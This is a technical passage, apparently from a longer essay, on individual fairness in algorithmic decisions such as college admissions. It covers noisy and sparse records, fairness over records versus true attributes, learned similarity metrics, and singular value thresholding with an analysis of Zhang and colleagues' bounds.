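Such errors directly affect the decision. If two applicants have exactly the same ability in mathematics, and the test's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 0.1, their scores will differ by 0.36 on average. At *L* = 1, the guarantee therefore lets the college give them chances of admission that differ by an average of 0.36, purely because of test error.

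Thin records are a worse problem, because here the guarantee can force the college to act wrongly instead of merely allowing it. Suppose a college fills blanks with zeros, sets *L* at 0.25 and gives an applicant with an empty file a 0.1 chance. A strong applicant has a true value of 0.8 on each of ten attributes, and the file contains exact readings of *k* of them. The file is then 0.8√*k* away from the empty one, so the applicant's chance can be at most 0.1 + 0.2√*k*:

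| Attributes in the file | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The cap applies even if the college has good reason to think that an applicant with one excellent result is excellent at most things. The college could then make a better guess about the applicant than the guarantee allows it to act on. Other ways of handling blanks also have problems, as the distance calculations for missing entries showed.

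Applicants can also choose what goes into their files. Suppose two applicants have a true value of −0.5 in mathematics, and the college admits each applicant with probability (1 + *x*)/2, where *x* is the recorded score and a blank counts as zero. The applicant who reports the score has a 0.25 chance of admission, and the one who leaves it out has a 0.5 chance. This rule satisfies the guarantee at *L* = 0.5, but anyone with a score below zero does better by leaving it out, which gives applicants who know this an advantage over those who don't.

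The college could respond by treating a blank as a bad score. That would remove the reward for hiding a bad score, but it would hurt applicants who never had the chance to take the test. If their files otherwise match those of applicants who hid a score, the guarantee requires the college to treat both groups equally. This is a serious problem when poorer students are less likely to report scores, as they are among Common App applicants.

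Finally, treating everybody identically always satisfies the fairness condition. The loss function is supposed to prevent this, but it has less influence as the fairness condition gets stricter. At *L* = 0, the linear program must give Dina, Emil and Faye the same chance of admission. It admits all three under the original losses and rejects all three if the loss for admitting Faye is 4. Friedler and colleagues' richness condition excludes both results, but a college can satisfy that condition by admitting one applicant and rejecting everyone else.

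Identical treatment is sometimes acceptable. Zhang and colleagues mention a government that has to send out COVID-19 relief quickly and knows little about how each household has fared. One might argue that it should send everyone the same amount, because any distinctions it drew would rest on unreliable data. A college with fewer places than applicants can treat them identically only by holding a lottery with equal odds, which means giving up on selecting students.

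### Who sets the metric

The harm from these drawbacks depends on the metric, which need not be a plain difference between files. Dwork and colleagues note that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. Their program works just as well with distances calculated from adjusted scores. Such an adjustment can correct a known bias in the record if somebody has the authority to make it and can estimate how large it should be.

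Dwork and colleagues argue that metrics are already in use, as in credit scores and formulas that combine grades with test results. They also suggest asking a panel of experts how far apart particular pairs of people are, but leave open how many questions the panel would have to answer. They wanted the learned distance to be within a fixed factor of the right one for every pair, which is a demanding target.

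*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, from May 2026, uses an easier type of question. Its method asks experts whether person *i* is more similar to person *j* or to person *k*, so nobody has to put a number on a distance. It allows for mistakes by assuming that experts answer correctly more often when the difference is large:

$$\Pr[\text{“}i\text{ is closer to }k\text{”}] = \frac{e^{d^2(i,j)}}{e^{d^2(i,j)}+e^{d^2(i,k)}}$$

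If the two squared distances are equal, the experts are equally likely to give either answer. They are right about 73% of the time if the squared distances differ by 1, and about 95% of the time if the difference is 3.

The algorithm learns a Mahalanobis distance, which is like ordinary distance except that each feature gets a weight and pairs of features can also count together. For example, good grades might matter more alongside a hard course load. The algorithm makes a rough first estimate of the weights from the answers, then improves it in small steps that each make the observed answers more probable. The paper proves that the estimate approaches the true weights as the numbers of people and steps grow.

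For each dataset in the experiments, the researchers drew a random "true" metric and simulated the experts' answers with the formula above. They then trained a neural network to be accurate and fair under the learned metric, and measured its fairness under both metrics.

The first of the paper's two measures is an average. It is calculated by searching for a nearby version of each person on whom the network does much worse, then dividing the error there by the original error. A value close to 1 indicates fairness. On the five datasets in the paper's main results, the learned and true metrics gave values within 1% of each other. On another dataset, about crime in American communities, the gap was 6%.

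The second measure is the largest ratio of outcome gap to distance over all pairs, which is the Lipschitz constant itself. Here the two metrics often disagreed:

| Dataset | Largest ratio, learned metric | Largest ratio, true metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 2.47 | 0.95 | 160% |
| Synthetic, mildly correlated features | 13.6 | 26.1 | 48% |
| Employment | 7.4 | 6.4 | 14% |
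| Diabetes | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4% |

The difference was above 10% on 8 of the 14 datasets. On 6 of the 14, the network was less fair under the true metric than under the learned one. In the second row of the table, a regulator relying on the learned metric would have certified an *L* about half its true value.

The paper recommends the average as the more practical measure because the maximum over all pairs is unstable. When two people are very close, a tiny error in their distance changes the ratio a lot. This is a fair statistical point, but individual fairness is a guarantee about every pair, so a good average doesn't show that it holds. The person who appeals may well belong to the worst pair.

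The method also needs many answers. The synthetic experiments had 120 people and included each possible question with probability one half, which comes to roughly 840,000 answers. A panel would need about 2,300 hours at ten seconds per answer. The experiments don't show how well the method works with the far smaller number of answers a real panel could give, or with people whose mistakes don't follow the formula.

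Even a perfectly learned metric of this kind would only measure distance between recorded features. A college could use it to decide how much a mathematics score should count relative to an essay, but not to learn what Ana would have scored in mathematics, because the experts who compare her file with Ben's are missing the same data as the algorithm.

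## The guarantee over true attributes

The true-attribute guarantee protects Ana and Ben because it is based on their abilities instead of their files. The college still has to decide from the files, so whether it can meet the guarantee depends on how closely the distances between applicants' files match the distances between their abilities.

### From people to records to outcomes

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision using three spaces, each with its own distance. The construct space contains people's true attributes, the observed space contains their records, and the decision space contains the outcomes. In one of their examples, intelligence belongs to the construct space, an IQ score to the observed space, and performance in college to the decision space.

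They use the term distortion for how much a step from one space to another changes distances. Between people and records, it is the smallest number ρ for which

$$|d(A_i,A_j)-d(Z_i,Z_j)|\le\rho\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

With blanks set to zero, the recorded distance between Ana and Ben is 1.6, although their true distance is 0. The recorded distance between Ben and Cleo is 0, although their true distance is 1.84. The distortion is therefore at least 1.84.

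Friedler and colleagues use the name "what you see is what you get" for the assumption that this distortion is very small, such as 0.01. A college that makes this assumption believes it can correctly compare applicants' true abilities using some combination of grades and test scores.

Under this assumption, their Theorem 4.1 shows that fairness over records carries over to people. The proof adds up the errors. If two people are truly a distance *t* apart, their records are at most *t* + ρ apart. If the rule keeps the gap in outcomes within ρ′ of the distance between records, the outcomes are at most *t* + ρ + ρ′ apart. The same argument works for the Lipschitz condition:

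$$D(f(i,Z),f(j,Z))\le L\,d(Z_i,Z_j)\le L\,d(A_i,A_j)+L\rho$$

Any rule that meets the observed-data guarantee thus also meets the true-attribute guarantee, with an extra allowance, or slack, of *L*ρ.

Suppose a mathematics test has errors of at most 0.1. Two applicants' scores can then be at most 0.2 further apart than their abilities, so ρ is 0.2. If the college admits an applicant with score *x* with probability (1 + *x*)/2, then *L* is 0.5 and the slack is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so equally able applicants have chances of admission that differ by at most 0.1. For Ana and Ben, the slack at the same *L* is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so the guarantee gives them very little protection.

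### When the record is biased

Friedler and colleagues think that ordinary methods for learning from noisy data can handle random noise. They are more worried about structural bias, where the observation process distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They cite research showing that SAT verbal questions work differently for African American students. They argue that no mechanism can guarantee individual fairness if there is structural bias.

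People who suspect structural bias often assume instead that true attributes have nearly the same distribution in every group. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "we're all equal". It can be a factual belief, or a decision to treat groups as equal because their differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school.

A college can use the assumption that the groups are equal on average to correct applicants' scores. Suppose better-off applicants score 0.2 higher on average than poorer ones. If the assumption is correct, the whole gap is measurement error, and subtracting 0.2 from the better-off applicants' scores removes it. But if half of the gap is real, the subtraction leaves a better-off applicant 0.1 below an equally able poorer one. Even when the assumption is correct, the college cannot use it to establish that Ana and Ben are equals,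 because it concerns groups and not individuals.

Records alone cannot show which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the example of reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will overstate how often that group reoffends. But true reoffending typically can't be measured, so nobody knows whether the groups really differ. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes the framework on related grounds, because its definition of structural bias compares records with a construct space that nobody can know.

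A result from group fairness shows what can go wrong when a proxy replaces the true attribute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) considers an organization that wants its predictions to be unrelated to group membership but doesn't know who belongs to which group. The organization guesses each person's group from other data and makes its predictions fair between the guessed groups.

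The counterexample has two equally large groups, plus and minus, and one feature *x* between 0 and 1. In the plus group, 80% of people are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and 20% from 0.75 to 1. In the minus group, 60% are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.75 and 40% from 0.75 to 1. The best guess of a person's group is "plus" for *x* up to 0.5 and "minus" above it, which is right for 90% of people.

The organization then predicts *x* + 0.3 for everyone it guesses to be plus and *x* − 0.2 for everyone else. Predictions in each guessed group are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so the rule is perfectly fair between the guessed groups. But in the true groups, 40% of plus members and 60% of minus members get a prediction below 0.55. This difference arises because the organization counted plus members with high values of *x* as minus.

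A second counterexample shows that the opposite approach can also fail. Its rule is perfectly fair when given people's true groups, but when given guesses of those groups instead, it produces a prediction above 0.625 for 25% of one group and 50% of the other. Generali Lince and colleagues call the general result folklore because they could not find a precise earlier reference.

In individual fairness, the record has the role of the guess. Fairness with respect to a stand-in is guaranteed to carry over to the real thing only under a further assumption about how the two are related, such as the small distortion in Theorem 4.1. The counterexamples don't show that it always fails to carry over.

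### Why an exact guarantee can force a constant rule

Suppose a college wants no slack at all. Two equally able applicants must have exactly the same chance of admission, whatever files they end up with. This is the strictest after-the-fact reading of the true-attribute guarantee, because it applies once the measurements are in. In many pools, only a rule that treats everybody identically can meet it:

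1. The college cannot see the true attributes, so its rule must meet the guarantee for every set of true attributes that could lie behind the files.
2. If the same true profile could have produced Dina's file and Emil's, Dina and Emil may be equals. Their true distance may then be zero, so they must have the same chance, however large *L* is.
3. If the same reasoning links Emil to Faye, all three must have the same chance, even if no single profile could have produced both Dina's file and Faye's.
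4. If chains of such links connect everyone in the pool, everyone must have the same chance.

Dina, Emil and Faye scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in mathematics. If the test's errors are at most 0.1, an ability of 0.8 could have produced both Dina's score and Emil's. No single ability could have produced both Emil's score and Faye's, but a fourth applicant who scored 0.55 could have the same ability as either of them. The college would then have to give all four the same chance.

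If the errors follow a bell curve, any ability can produce any score, so every pair is linked directly. Blanks can have the same effect. If each attribute can go missing by chance, anybody could have ended up with an empty file, so the college must give everyone the same chance if even one file in the pool is empty. With ten attributes and a density of 0.4, about 6 files in 1,000 are empty.

If every file contains an exact writing score, however, two applicants with different scores cannot be equals, and the college may treat them differently. Patterns across attributes can also break links by ruling out some of the profiles that could have produced a file, and matrix estimation relies on such patterns.

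Bias alone does not force a constant rule either, if the college knows exactly how the bias works. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, extend Friedler and colleagues' framework to records that depend on both aptitude and group, such as gender. They assume that within each group, each aptitude produces its own distinct set of recorded features. Someone who knows this mapping can translate a man's record into that of an equally able woman and check whether the two get the same treatment. Blanks in the records violate this assumption, since Ben and Cleo have different aptitudes but identical files.

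### Weaker forms of the guarantee

A little slack is enough to avoid the constant rule. With test errors of at most 0.1, the rule (1 + *x*)/2 keeps the chances of equally able applicants within 0.1 of each other, but still gives the lowest possible score a chance of 0 and the highest a chance of 1. This is possible because each link in a chain can change the chance by up to 0.1, so ten links can span the whole scale. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee with this kind of slack, where the amount depends on the error in estimating *A*.

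If errors have no upper limit, no fixed slack covers every case, but the guarantee can hold with high probability. With normally distributed errors and a variance of 0.1, two equally able applicants score within 0.88 of each other 95% of the time. Under the same rule, their chances then differ by at most 0.44. This limit is loose, and it isn't guaranteed for the other 5% of such pairs.

A looser standard is based on how many pairs of people a rule treats unfairly. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) defines individual unfairness as the probability that two randomly chosen people get outcomes further apart than their distance allows. Even when this rate is low, a few people can be treated very unfairly. A pool of 10,000 applicants contains about 50 million pairs, so a rate of 1% allows about 500,000 unfair pairs. The college could therefore treat about 50 applicants unfairly in comparison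 with every other applicant.

A limit on the average gap between similar people is weaker again, because many small gaps can offset a few large ones.

### Equal chances before measurement

A before-the-fact reading of the true-attribute guarantee compares people's chances before anyone sits the test. If records depend only on true attributes and luck, two equally able applicants have the same probability of ending up with any given file. They therefore have the same chance of admission under any fixed rule, even a hard cutoff. (If the rule also uses other people's files, it must ignore the order in which the files arrive.)

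For people who are not equals, the limit depends on how differently their records are distributed. Let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the distribution of records that person *i* might end up with. The total variation distance between *P*<sub>i</sub> and *P*<sub>j</sub> is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of records. A yes-or-no rule admits people whose records fall in a certain set, so

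$$|\Pr(i\text{ admitted})-\Pr(j\text{ admitted})|\le \mathrm{TV}(P_i,P_j)$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot make two sources easier to tell apart. It also holds for rules that use lotteries, because such rules are mixtures of yes-or-no rules. Dwork and colleagues use the same distance to compare groups. If two groups' outcome distributions are within ε in this distance, their chances of any set of outcomes differ by at most ε.

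The table describes a college that admits everyone who scores above 0.7 on a test with bell-shaped errors. The last column gives the share of pairs in which only one applicant is admitted, when both have a true ability of 0.8.

| Variance of errors | Chance at ability 0.8 | Chance at ability 0.6 | Gap | Equals with different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 47% |
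| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 49% |

At a variance of 0.1, the gap in chances is at most 1.26 times the gap in ability, because noise in the test has the same smoothing effect as a lottery. The cutoff therefore meets the before-the-fact guarantee at *L* = 1.26, although no finite *L* lets a cutoff meet the observed-data guarantee for every possible pair of scores.

A weakness of the before-the-fact reading is that it is easier to satisfy when the test is worse. As the test gets noisier, the gap between an able applicant's chance of admission and a weaker applicant's shrinks, so the rule meets a stricter *L*, even though more pairs of equally able applicants get different results. The college also selects worse students. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) shows that noise lowers the best performance a decision-maker can achieve, even when the decision-maker is limited to rules that satisfy a group-fairness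 condition.

Fairness can also be assessed when only some of the chance events have happened. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) studies exams in which each student gets a random set of questions. If the grade is the plain average of a student's results, nobody has an advantage before the questions are drawn. After the draw but before the exam, a student with hard questions can expect a lower grade than an equally good student with easy ones. Luck in answering the questions then also affects the grade. The paper proposes a grading rule that estimates the questions' difficulty and adjusts for it, which makes grades fairer after the draw.

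Sparse records have similar stages, since the observation process determines which attributes are measured and how much error is added. An applicant may have had the same chance as everyone else of being measured in a strong subject, but once the college knows which subjects were measured, it can take that into account.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that democratic societies usually want equal treatment after the fact but accept some policies that provide it only beforehand. A randomized medical trial, for example, gives every participant the same chance of receiving the new treatment, but only some receive it.

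### When wealth and access shape the record

Equal chances beforehand require that only true attributes and luck affect the record. If circumstances such as family income also affect it, two equally able people can have different distributions of records, with a total variation distance above zero.

Two applicants each have a true ability of 0.6, but one can afford retakes that add 0.2 to the expected score. If scores have a variance of 0.1 and the college applies a cutoff of 0.7 to both, then before the test the applicant who can afford retakes has a 0.62 chance of admission and the other has a 0.38 chance.

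Missing data can create larger gaps. Suppose a college sees each of ten attributes with probability 0.8 for better-off applicants and 0.4 for poorer ones, and admits anyone with at least seven attributes on file. It admits 88% of the better-off applicants and 5% of the poorer ones, even if all of them are equally able. A college that fills blanks with zeros and adds up the results may come close to this rule without openly adopting it.

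Unequal accuracy matters even when nobody's scores are too high or too low on average. In the table above, an applicant with an ability of 0.8 has a 0.84 chance with the most accurate test and a 0.56 chance with the least accurate one. An applicant with an ability of 0.6 is better off with the least accurate one. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) considers a fairness criterion based on whether people would prefer to belong to another group, assuming they would take on that group's measurement noise. Anyone who wants an accurate decision would gain by moving to a group with less noise.

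Personal choice is a harder case. If a student could easily have reported a score but chose not to, the college may reasonably treat the blank as the student's responsibility. But that choice may also depend on whether the student had a counsellor who knew which scores to send.

These differences affect which complaints each reading supports. Suppose a student had no test centre nearby, while an equally able student in a richer area had one. The first student's complaint is that the two never had the same chance. This fits the before-the-fact reading, and the remedy is to provide a test centre. An auditor could investigate the complaint without knowing this student's ability, for example by giving the same longer test to random samples from both areas and comparing admission rates at each level of ability.

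A student who was ill on the day of the test usually has no complaint of this kind, because illness could have affected anyone. They can still object after the fact that someone equally good got in, and the natural remedy is another test. A student who drew a hard exam paper has a complaint at the stage in between, which the college can address by adjusting for the difficulty of the questions.

### What the guarantee protects and what it assumes

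The strongest reason to keep the true-attribute guarantee is that it identifies injustices that a comparison of records can miss. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's income over a fixed one-month period. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, and the system would then treat them as earning £2,000 a month and deny them support.

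Both payments in that record are real. A person who truly earns £2,000 a month could have the same recorded income, and if the rest of their files matched, the observed-data guarantee would require treating the two people the same. The error is visible only when their true incomes are compared. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms in computational systems come from such mismatches between a concept and the way a system measures it, and that these harms are hard to anticipate when people treat the two as the same.

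The main argument against the guarantee is that it is hard to verify. Friedler and colleagues also apply this objection to Dwork and colleagues' original proposal. They interpret its similarity metric as a distance between true attributes, which nobody can know without an assumption such as "what you see is what you get".

A college could use repeated tests to estimate how noisy its scores are, but not to detect an advantage that a student has on every test. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of such persistent error from dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more.

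Even with perfect tests, somebody would still have to decide what the true attributes are. Suppose Gita has a true ability of 0.4 in mathematics today but would have reached 0.8 at Hugo's school, and Hugo's true ability is 0.8. If the college cares about present ability, they are 0.4 apart, and at *L* = 1 their chances may differ by up to 0.4. If it cares about what they would have achieved with the same schooling, the distance is zero and their chances must be equal.

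Friedler and colleagues consider several possible aims for college admissions. A college may want students with high achievement when they apply, or students with high potential at birth, or it may want admissions to offset differences in class background. Each aim produces a different construct space. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer's view that people should not suffer for their circumstances or for bad luck but should be held responsible for their effort and choices. On this view, disagreement over which aim to adopt is about the age at which responsibility begins.

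Effort may depend on circumstances. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models the cost of an effort *m* as *Cm*²/2, where *C* depends on the candidate's group and can reflect parents' income or country of origin. Effort raises the candidate's expected quality. If each unit of effort brought a fixed benefit *b*, the best choice of effort would be *b*/*C*, so a candidate with twice the *C* would make half the effort. The resulting difference in quality is real, and a guarantee based on present quality allows the college to act on it.

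*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) places such disagreements on a spectrum. At one end, formal equality of opportunity rewards people for the relevant qualifications they already have, and does not consider it unfair if social inequality kept them from gaining more. At the other end, substantive equality of opportunity treats each selection as a way to distribute opportunities to develop skills. Gita has no claim to the same chance as Hugo on the formal view, but may have a strong one on the substantive view.

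Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics, where those affected will find them harder to discuss. By that standard, a college that adopts the true-attribute guarantee should publish which attributes it includes in *A*, and whether "ability" means an applicant's ability today or the ability the applicant would have had with better schooling.

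## Estimating the missing data before deciding

A college with sparse and noisy files can first estimate applicants' true attributes and then compare the estimates. Zhang and colleagues propose singular value thresholding (SVT) for this, and argue that it can help meet both fairness guarantees without making predictions worse. The method assumes that a few hidden dimensions, such as general academic ability, account for most of the differences between people. The number of these dimensions is the rank of the matrix, *r*.

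### SVT on a pool of four applicants

SVT has four steps:

1. Replace every blank in *Z* with a zero.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of components. Each component multiplies one weight per person by one weight per attribute, and its singular value measures its size.
3. Keep the components whose singular values exceed a threshold τ, and drop the rest as noise.
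4. Rescale the kept components, add them up, and cut off anything below −1 or above 1.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat A=\text{clip}\Big(\sum_{\ell:\,\sigma_\ell>\tau}\psi(\sigma_\ell)\,u_\ell v_\ell^{\top}\Big)$$

Here σ<sub>ℓ</sub> is a singular value, *u*<sub>ℓ</sub> holds the weights of the people and *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> those of the attributes. The function ψ does the rescaling, usually by dividing by the observed density *p̂*, because filling blanks with zeros shrinks the average entry by that factor.

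Ana and Ben from the earlier example both have a true value of 0.8 on all four attributes, but their files don't overlap. Two more applicants, Ines and Jonas, have the same true values and complete files. There is no noise, and the threshold is 2.

| | File with zeros for blanks | Component 1 (σ = 2.53) | Component 2 (σ = 1.13) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 | all 0.4 | −0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | all 0.53 |
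| Ben | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | all 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | all 0.53 |
| Ines | all 0.8 | all 0.8 | all 0 | all 1 |
| Jonas | all 0.8 | all 0.8 | all 0 | all 1 |

The threshold removes the second component, which contains only the pattern of blanks. Twelve of the sixteen entries are filled, so step 4 divides the first component by 0.75. This turns 0.4 into 0.53 and 0.8 into 1.07. The last step then lowers 1.07 to 1.

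Ana and Ben now have identical estimates, because the complete files of Ines and Jonas show that the four attributes are correlated. But SVT places Ana and Ben well below Ines and Jonas, who are no better, because it divides every file by the same density. This scales half-empty files up too little and full ones too much.

### The guarantee over records

After SVT, a second algorithm *h* makes the decisions from the estimated matrix. Zhang and colleagues assume that *h* is already fair on complete data, meaning that for every complete matrix *B*,

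$$D(h(i,B),h(j,B))\le K_1\|B_i-B_j\|_2$$

The symbol ‖·‖₂ denotes ordinary distance. If the college gives each applicant a chance of (1 + *x*)/2, where *x* is the average of four attributes, then *K*₁ is 0.25. A college that applies a cutoff to the estimates fails this assumption, and SVT does not fix that.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the combined rule *f*, which runs SVT and then *h*:

$$D(f(i,Z),f(j,Z))\le K_1K_2\|Z_i-Z_j\|_1$$

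$$K_2=\sqrt n\cdot\max_k\|z_k\|_1\cdot\Big\|\sum_{\ell:\,\sigma_\ell>\tau}\frac{\psi(\sigma_\ell)}{\sigma_\ell^2}u_\ell v_\ell^\top\Big\|_{\max}$$

The distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all attributes, and *z*<sub>k</sub> is column *k* of the zero-filled matrix. The last factor is the largest absolute value among the entries of a matrix.

The proof starts from the fact that a person's weight in a component depends on that person's own row:

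$$u_{\ell i}-u_{\ell j}=\frac{(Z_i-Z_j)\cdot Z^\top u_\ell}{\sigma_\ell^2}$$

People with similar files therefore have similar weights in every component. The threshold has removed the components with small singular values, for which dividing by σ<sub>ℓ</sub>² could magnify a tiny difference. The remaining step is to bound the size of each factor.

For the four applicants, *K*₂ is 0.8, and Zhang and colleagues treat a value below 1 as a sign that *h* with SVT is fairer than *h* alone. But the limit for *h* alone uses ordinary distance, while the limit with SVT uses summed differences. Ana's and Ines's files are 1.13 apart by the first measure and 1.6 apart by the second. With *h* alone, their chances may differ by up to 0.25 × 1.13 = 0.28. With SVT, they may differ by up to 0.25 × 0.8 × 1.6 = 0.32, which is a looser limit even though *K*₂ is below 1.

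The summed distance between two files can be up to √*s* times the ordinary distance, where *s* is the number of attributes on which they differ. The limit is therefore guaranteed to be tighter only if *K*₂ is below 1/√*s*, which is 0.1 for files that differ on 100 attributes.

Corollary 4.2 simplifies the constant. If ψ multiplies each singular value by a fixed number β, then

$$K_2\le \frac{\beta\sqrt{\mu_1 r m}}{\tau}$$

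where *r* is the number of components kept. The corollary assumes "strong incoherence" with parameter μ₁, a condition that stops any single cell from dominating the sum of the products *u*<sub>ℓ</sub>*v*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>⊤</sup>. If τ is of order β√*n*, the bound is of order √(*rm*/*n*), so it falls below 1 once there are many more attributes than people times hidden dimensions.

### The guarantee over true attributes

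Theorem 4.3 says that

$$D(f(i,Z),f(j,Z))\le K_1\|A_i-A_j\|+2K_1\max_k\|\hat A_k-A_k\|$$

The second term is the slack, and it depends on the person whose row SVT estimates worst. The proof is the triangle inequality. The way from *Â*<sub>i</sub> to *Â*<sub>j</sub> cannot be longer than the detour through *A*<sub>i</sub> and *A*<sub>j</sub>:

$$\|\hat A_i-\hat A_j\|\le\|\hat A_i-A_i\|+\|A_i-A_j\|+\|A_j-\hat A_j\|$$

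The first and last terms are each at most the largest row error, and multiplying everything by *K*₁ gives the theorem.

Ana and Ines have the same true attributes, so their true distance is zero and the bound on the gap between their chances is just the slack. SVT is off by 0.27 on each of Ana's four attributes, which gives her row an error of 0.53, the largest in the pool. The slack is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 0.53 = 0.27. The college gives Ana a chance of 0.77 and Ines a chance of 1, a gap of 0.23, which is within the bound.

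The proof does not use any property specific to SVT, so the theorem holds for any method of filling in the matrix, including guessing. The strength of its guarantee depends entirely on how large the row errors are.

### How accurate SVT is

Zhang and colleagues adapt their accuracy result from a theorem in Chatterjee's *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding* (2012). The method uses the threshold (2 + η)√(*np̂*), where η is a small positive number such as 0.01. Singular values of pure noise rarely exceed this threshold, so larger singular values probably reflect real structure. The college doesn't need to know the rank in advance.

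The theorem assumes that the readings are independent of each other and lie between −1 and 1, and that every entry has the same probability *p* of being measured. This probability must not be too small, roughly well above 1/*n*. For *n* ≥ *m*, the mean squared error per entry is then at most

$$C\min\left\{\frac{\|A\|_*}{m\sqrt{np}},\ \frac{\|A\|_*^2}{mn},\ 1\right\}+C'e^{-cnp}$$

The nuclear norm ‖*A*‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the singular values of *A*. The last term is negligible for long records. The constants don't depend on the size of the matrix, but nobody has given them values.

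If *A* has rank *r* and entries between −1 and 1, its nuclear norm is at most √(*rmn*). Putting this into the first expression gives a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{mp}}$$

The product *mp* is the number of people with a reading for a typical attribute. Estimation works when this number is large compared with the number of hidden dimensions. Chatterjee also proves that this requirement applies to every estimator, because for some matrices of rank *r* the error stays above a constant times (1 − *p*) raised to the power *m*/*r* (rounded down). Without the constant, this bound is the chance that an attribute is blank for everyone in a group of *m*/*r* people. With 20 applicants, 10 hidden dimensions and a density of 0.2, that chance is 0.64.

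### The two data regimes

Zhang and colleagues combine the corollary with Chatterjee's threshold to distinguish two situations. In the first, people have many attributes relative to *r*, *m* and the density, so SVT removes noise from each person's row but leaves enough information to tell people apart. They conclude that both guarantees can then hold alongside good predictions.

With few attributes per person, singular value thresholding (SVT) smooths across people and makes everybody look alike. The paper says this doesn't necessarily improve individual fairness, and compares it to rounding scores to 0 or 1, which makes treatment mostly uniform but fails the individual fairness guarantee.

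Zhang and colleagues place their pandemic-relief example in this regime. If equal payments are the best policy anyway, it matters less that SVT makes households look alike.

The border between the regimes is unclear because the paper's two versions give different formulas. The published conference version puts it at *n* = *rmp̂*, so sparser data make the condition easier to meet. The preprint puts it at *n* = *rm*/*p̂*, so sparser data make it harder. Substituting β = 1/*p̂* and the threshold into Corollary 4.2 gives *rm*/*p̂*³. This improves to *rm*/*p̂*, which agrees with the preprint, because a column contains only about *mp̂* readings rather than the *m* that the corollary allows for. For 2,000 people, five hidden dimensions and a density of 0.1, the published formula requires more than 1,000 attributes and the preprint's requires more than 100,000.

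The published version also says that *K*₂ is above 1 when people have few attributes. This doesn't follow from the corollary, which only gives an upper limit on *K*₂. The true value can be far below that limit, and often is in the simulations covered in the next section.

### A gap in the corollary, and a way around it

The proof of Corollary 4.2 contains a step that is not valid in general. The corollary needs a bound on the largest entry of the matrix in which each component is divided by its own singular value. Zhang and colleagues replace every singular value with the threshold and move 1/τ outside:

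$$\Big\|\sum_\ell \frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}u_\ell v_\ell^\top\Big\|_{\max}\le\frac1\tau\Big\|\sum_\ell u_\ell v_\ell^\top\Big\|_{\max}$$

This would be fine if all the terms were positive. But positive and negative terms can partly cancel on the right and cancel less on the left, where the weights differ. Consider a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.2, and these two products:

$$u_1v_1^\top=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_2v_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.3\\0.3&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

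The largest entry of their sum is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.19, which keeps both components, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.19 = 4.2. The top left entry on the left-hand side is −0.1/1 + 0.9/0.2 = 4.4, so the inequality fails. The corollary's final bound still holds for this matrix because other steps in the proof are loose.

A different assumption repairs the step. Chen (2013), in *Incoherence-Optimal Matrix Completion*, distinguishes two conditions. Standard incoherence, with parameter μ₀, requires that no person and no attribute carries too large a share of the kept components. Joint incoherence, the "strong" version in the corollary, also requires the weights of people and attributes to be unaligned with each other, which Chen calls unintuitive and restrictive. Under the standard condition every cell of the left-hand matrix is at most μ₀*r*/(τ√(*mn*)), whatever the signs. The corollary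 then reads

$$K_2\le\frac{\beta\mu_0 r\sqrt m}{\tau}$$

with *r* in place of √*r*. The price is that the number of attributes must exceed something proportional to *r*²*m* instead of *rm*. (The footnote about relief payments in the published version still has *r*²*m*.)

There is a shorter argument that gives a better result. Before clipping, SVT turns each file into

$$\hat A_i=\frac{1}{\hat p}\,Z_i\Pi,\qquad \Pi=\sum_{\ell:\,\sigma_\ell>\tau}v_\ell v_\ell^\top$$

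The matrix Π is a projection, which keeps the part of a file that fits the kept patterns and discards the rest. A projection never increases distances, and neither does clipping. For every matrix and every threshold, therefore,

$$\|\hat A_i-\hat A_j\|_2\le\frac1{\hat p}\|Z_i-Z_j\|_2$$

With standard incoherence for the attributes, the same argument gives a limit in terms of summed differences, with *K*₂ = √(μ₀*r*/*n*)/*p̂*. Neither limit contains the number of people. For the four applicants, *K*₂ is 0.67, compared with 0.8 from Theorem 4.1. By this limit, SVT itself can turn a tiny difference between two files into a large one only if the density is also tiny, so the comparison with rounding is misleading.

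### People or attributes?

Under the corollary, strengthening one guarantee weakens the other. The table shows this for five hidden dimensions and a density of 0.1, with all unknown constants and incoherence parameters set to 1.

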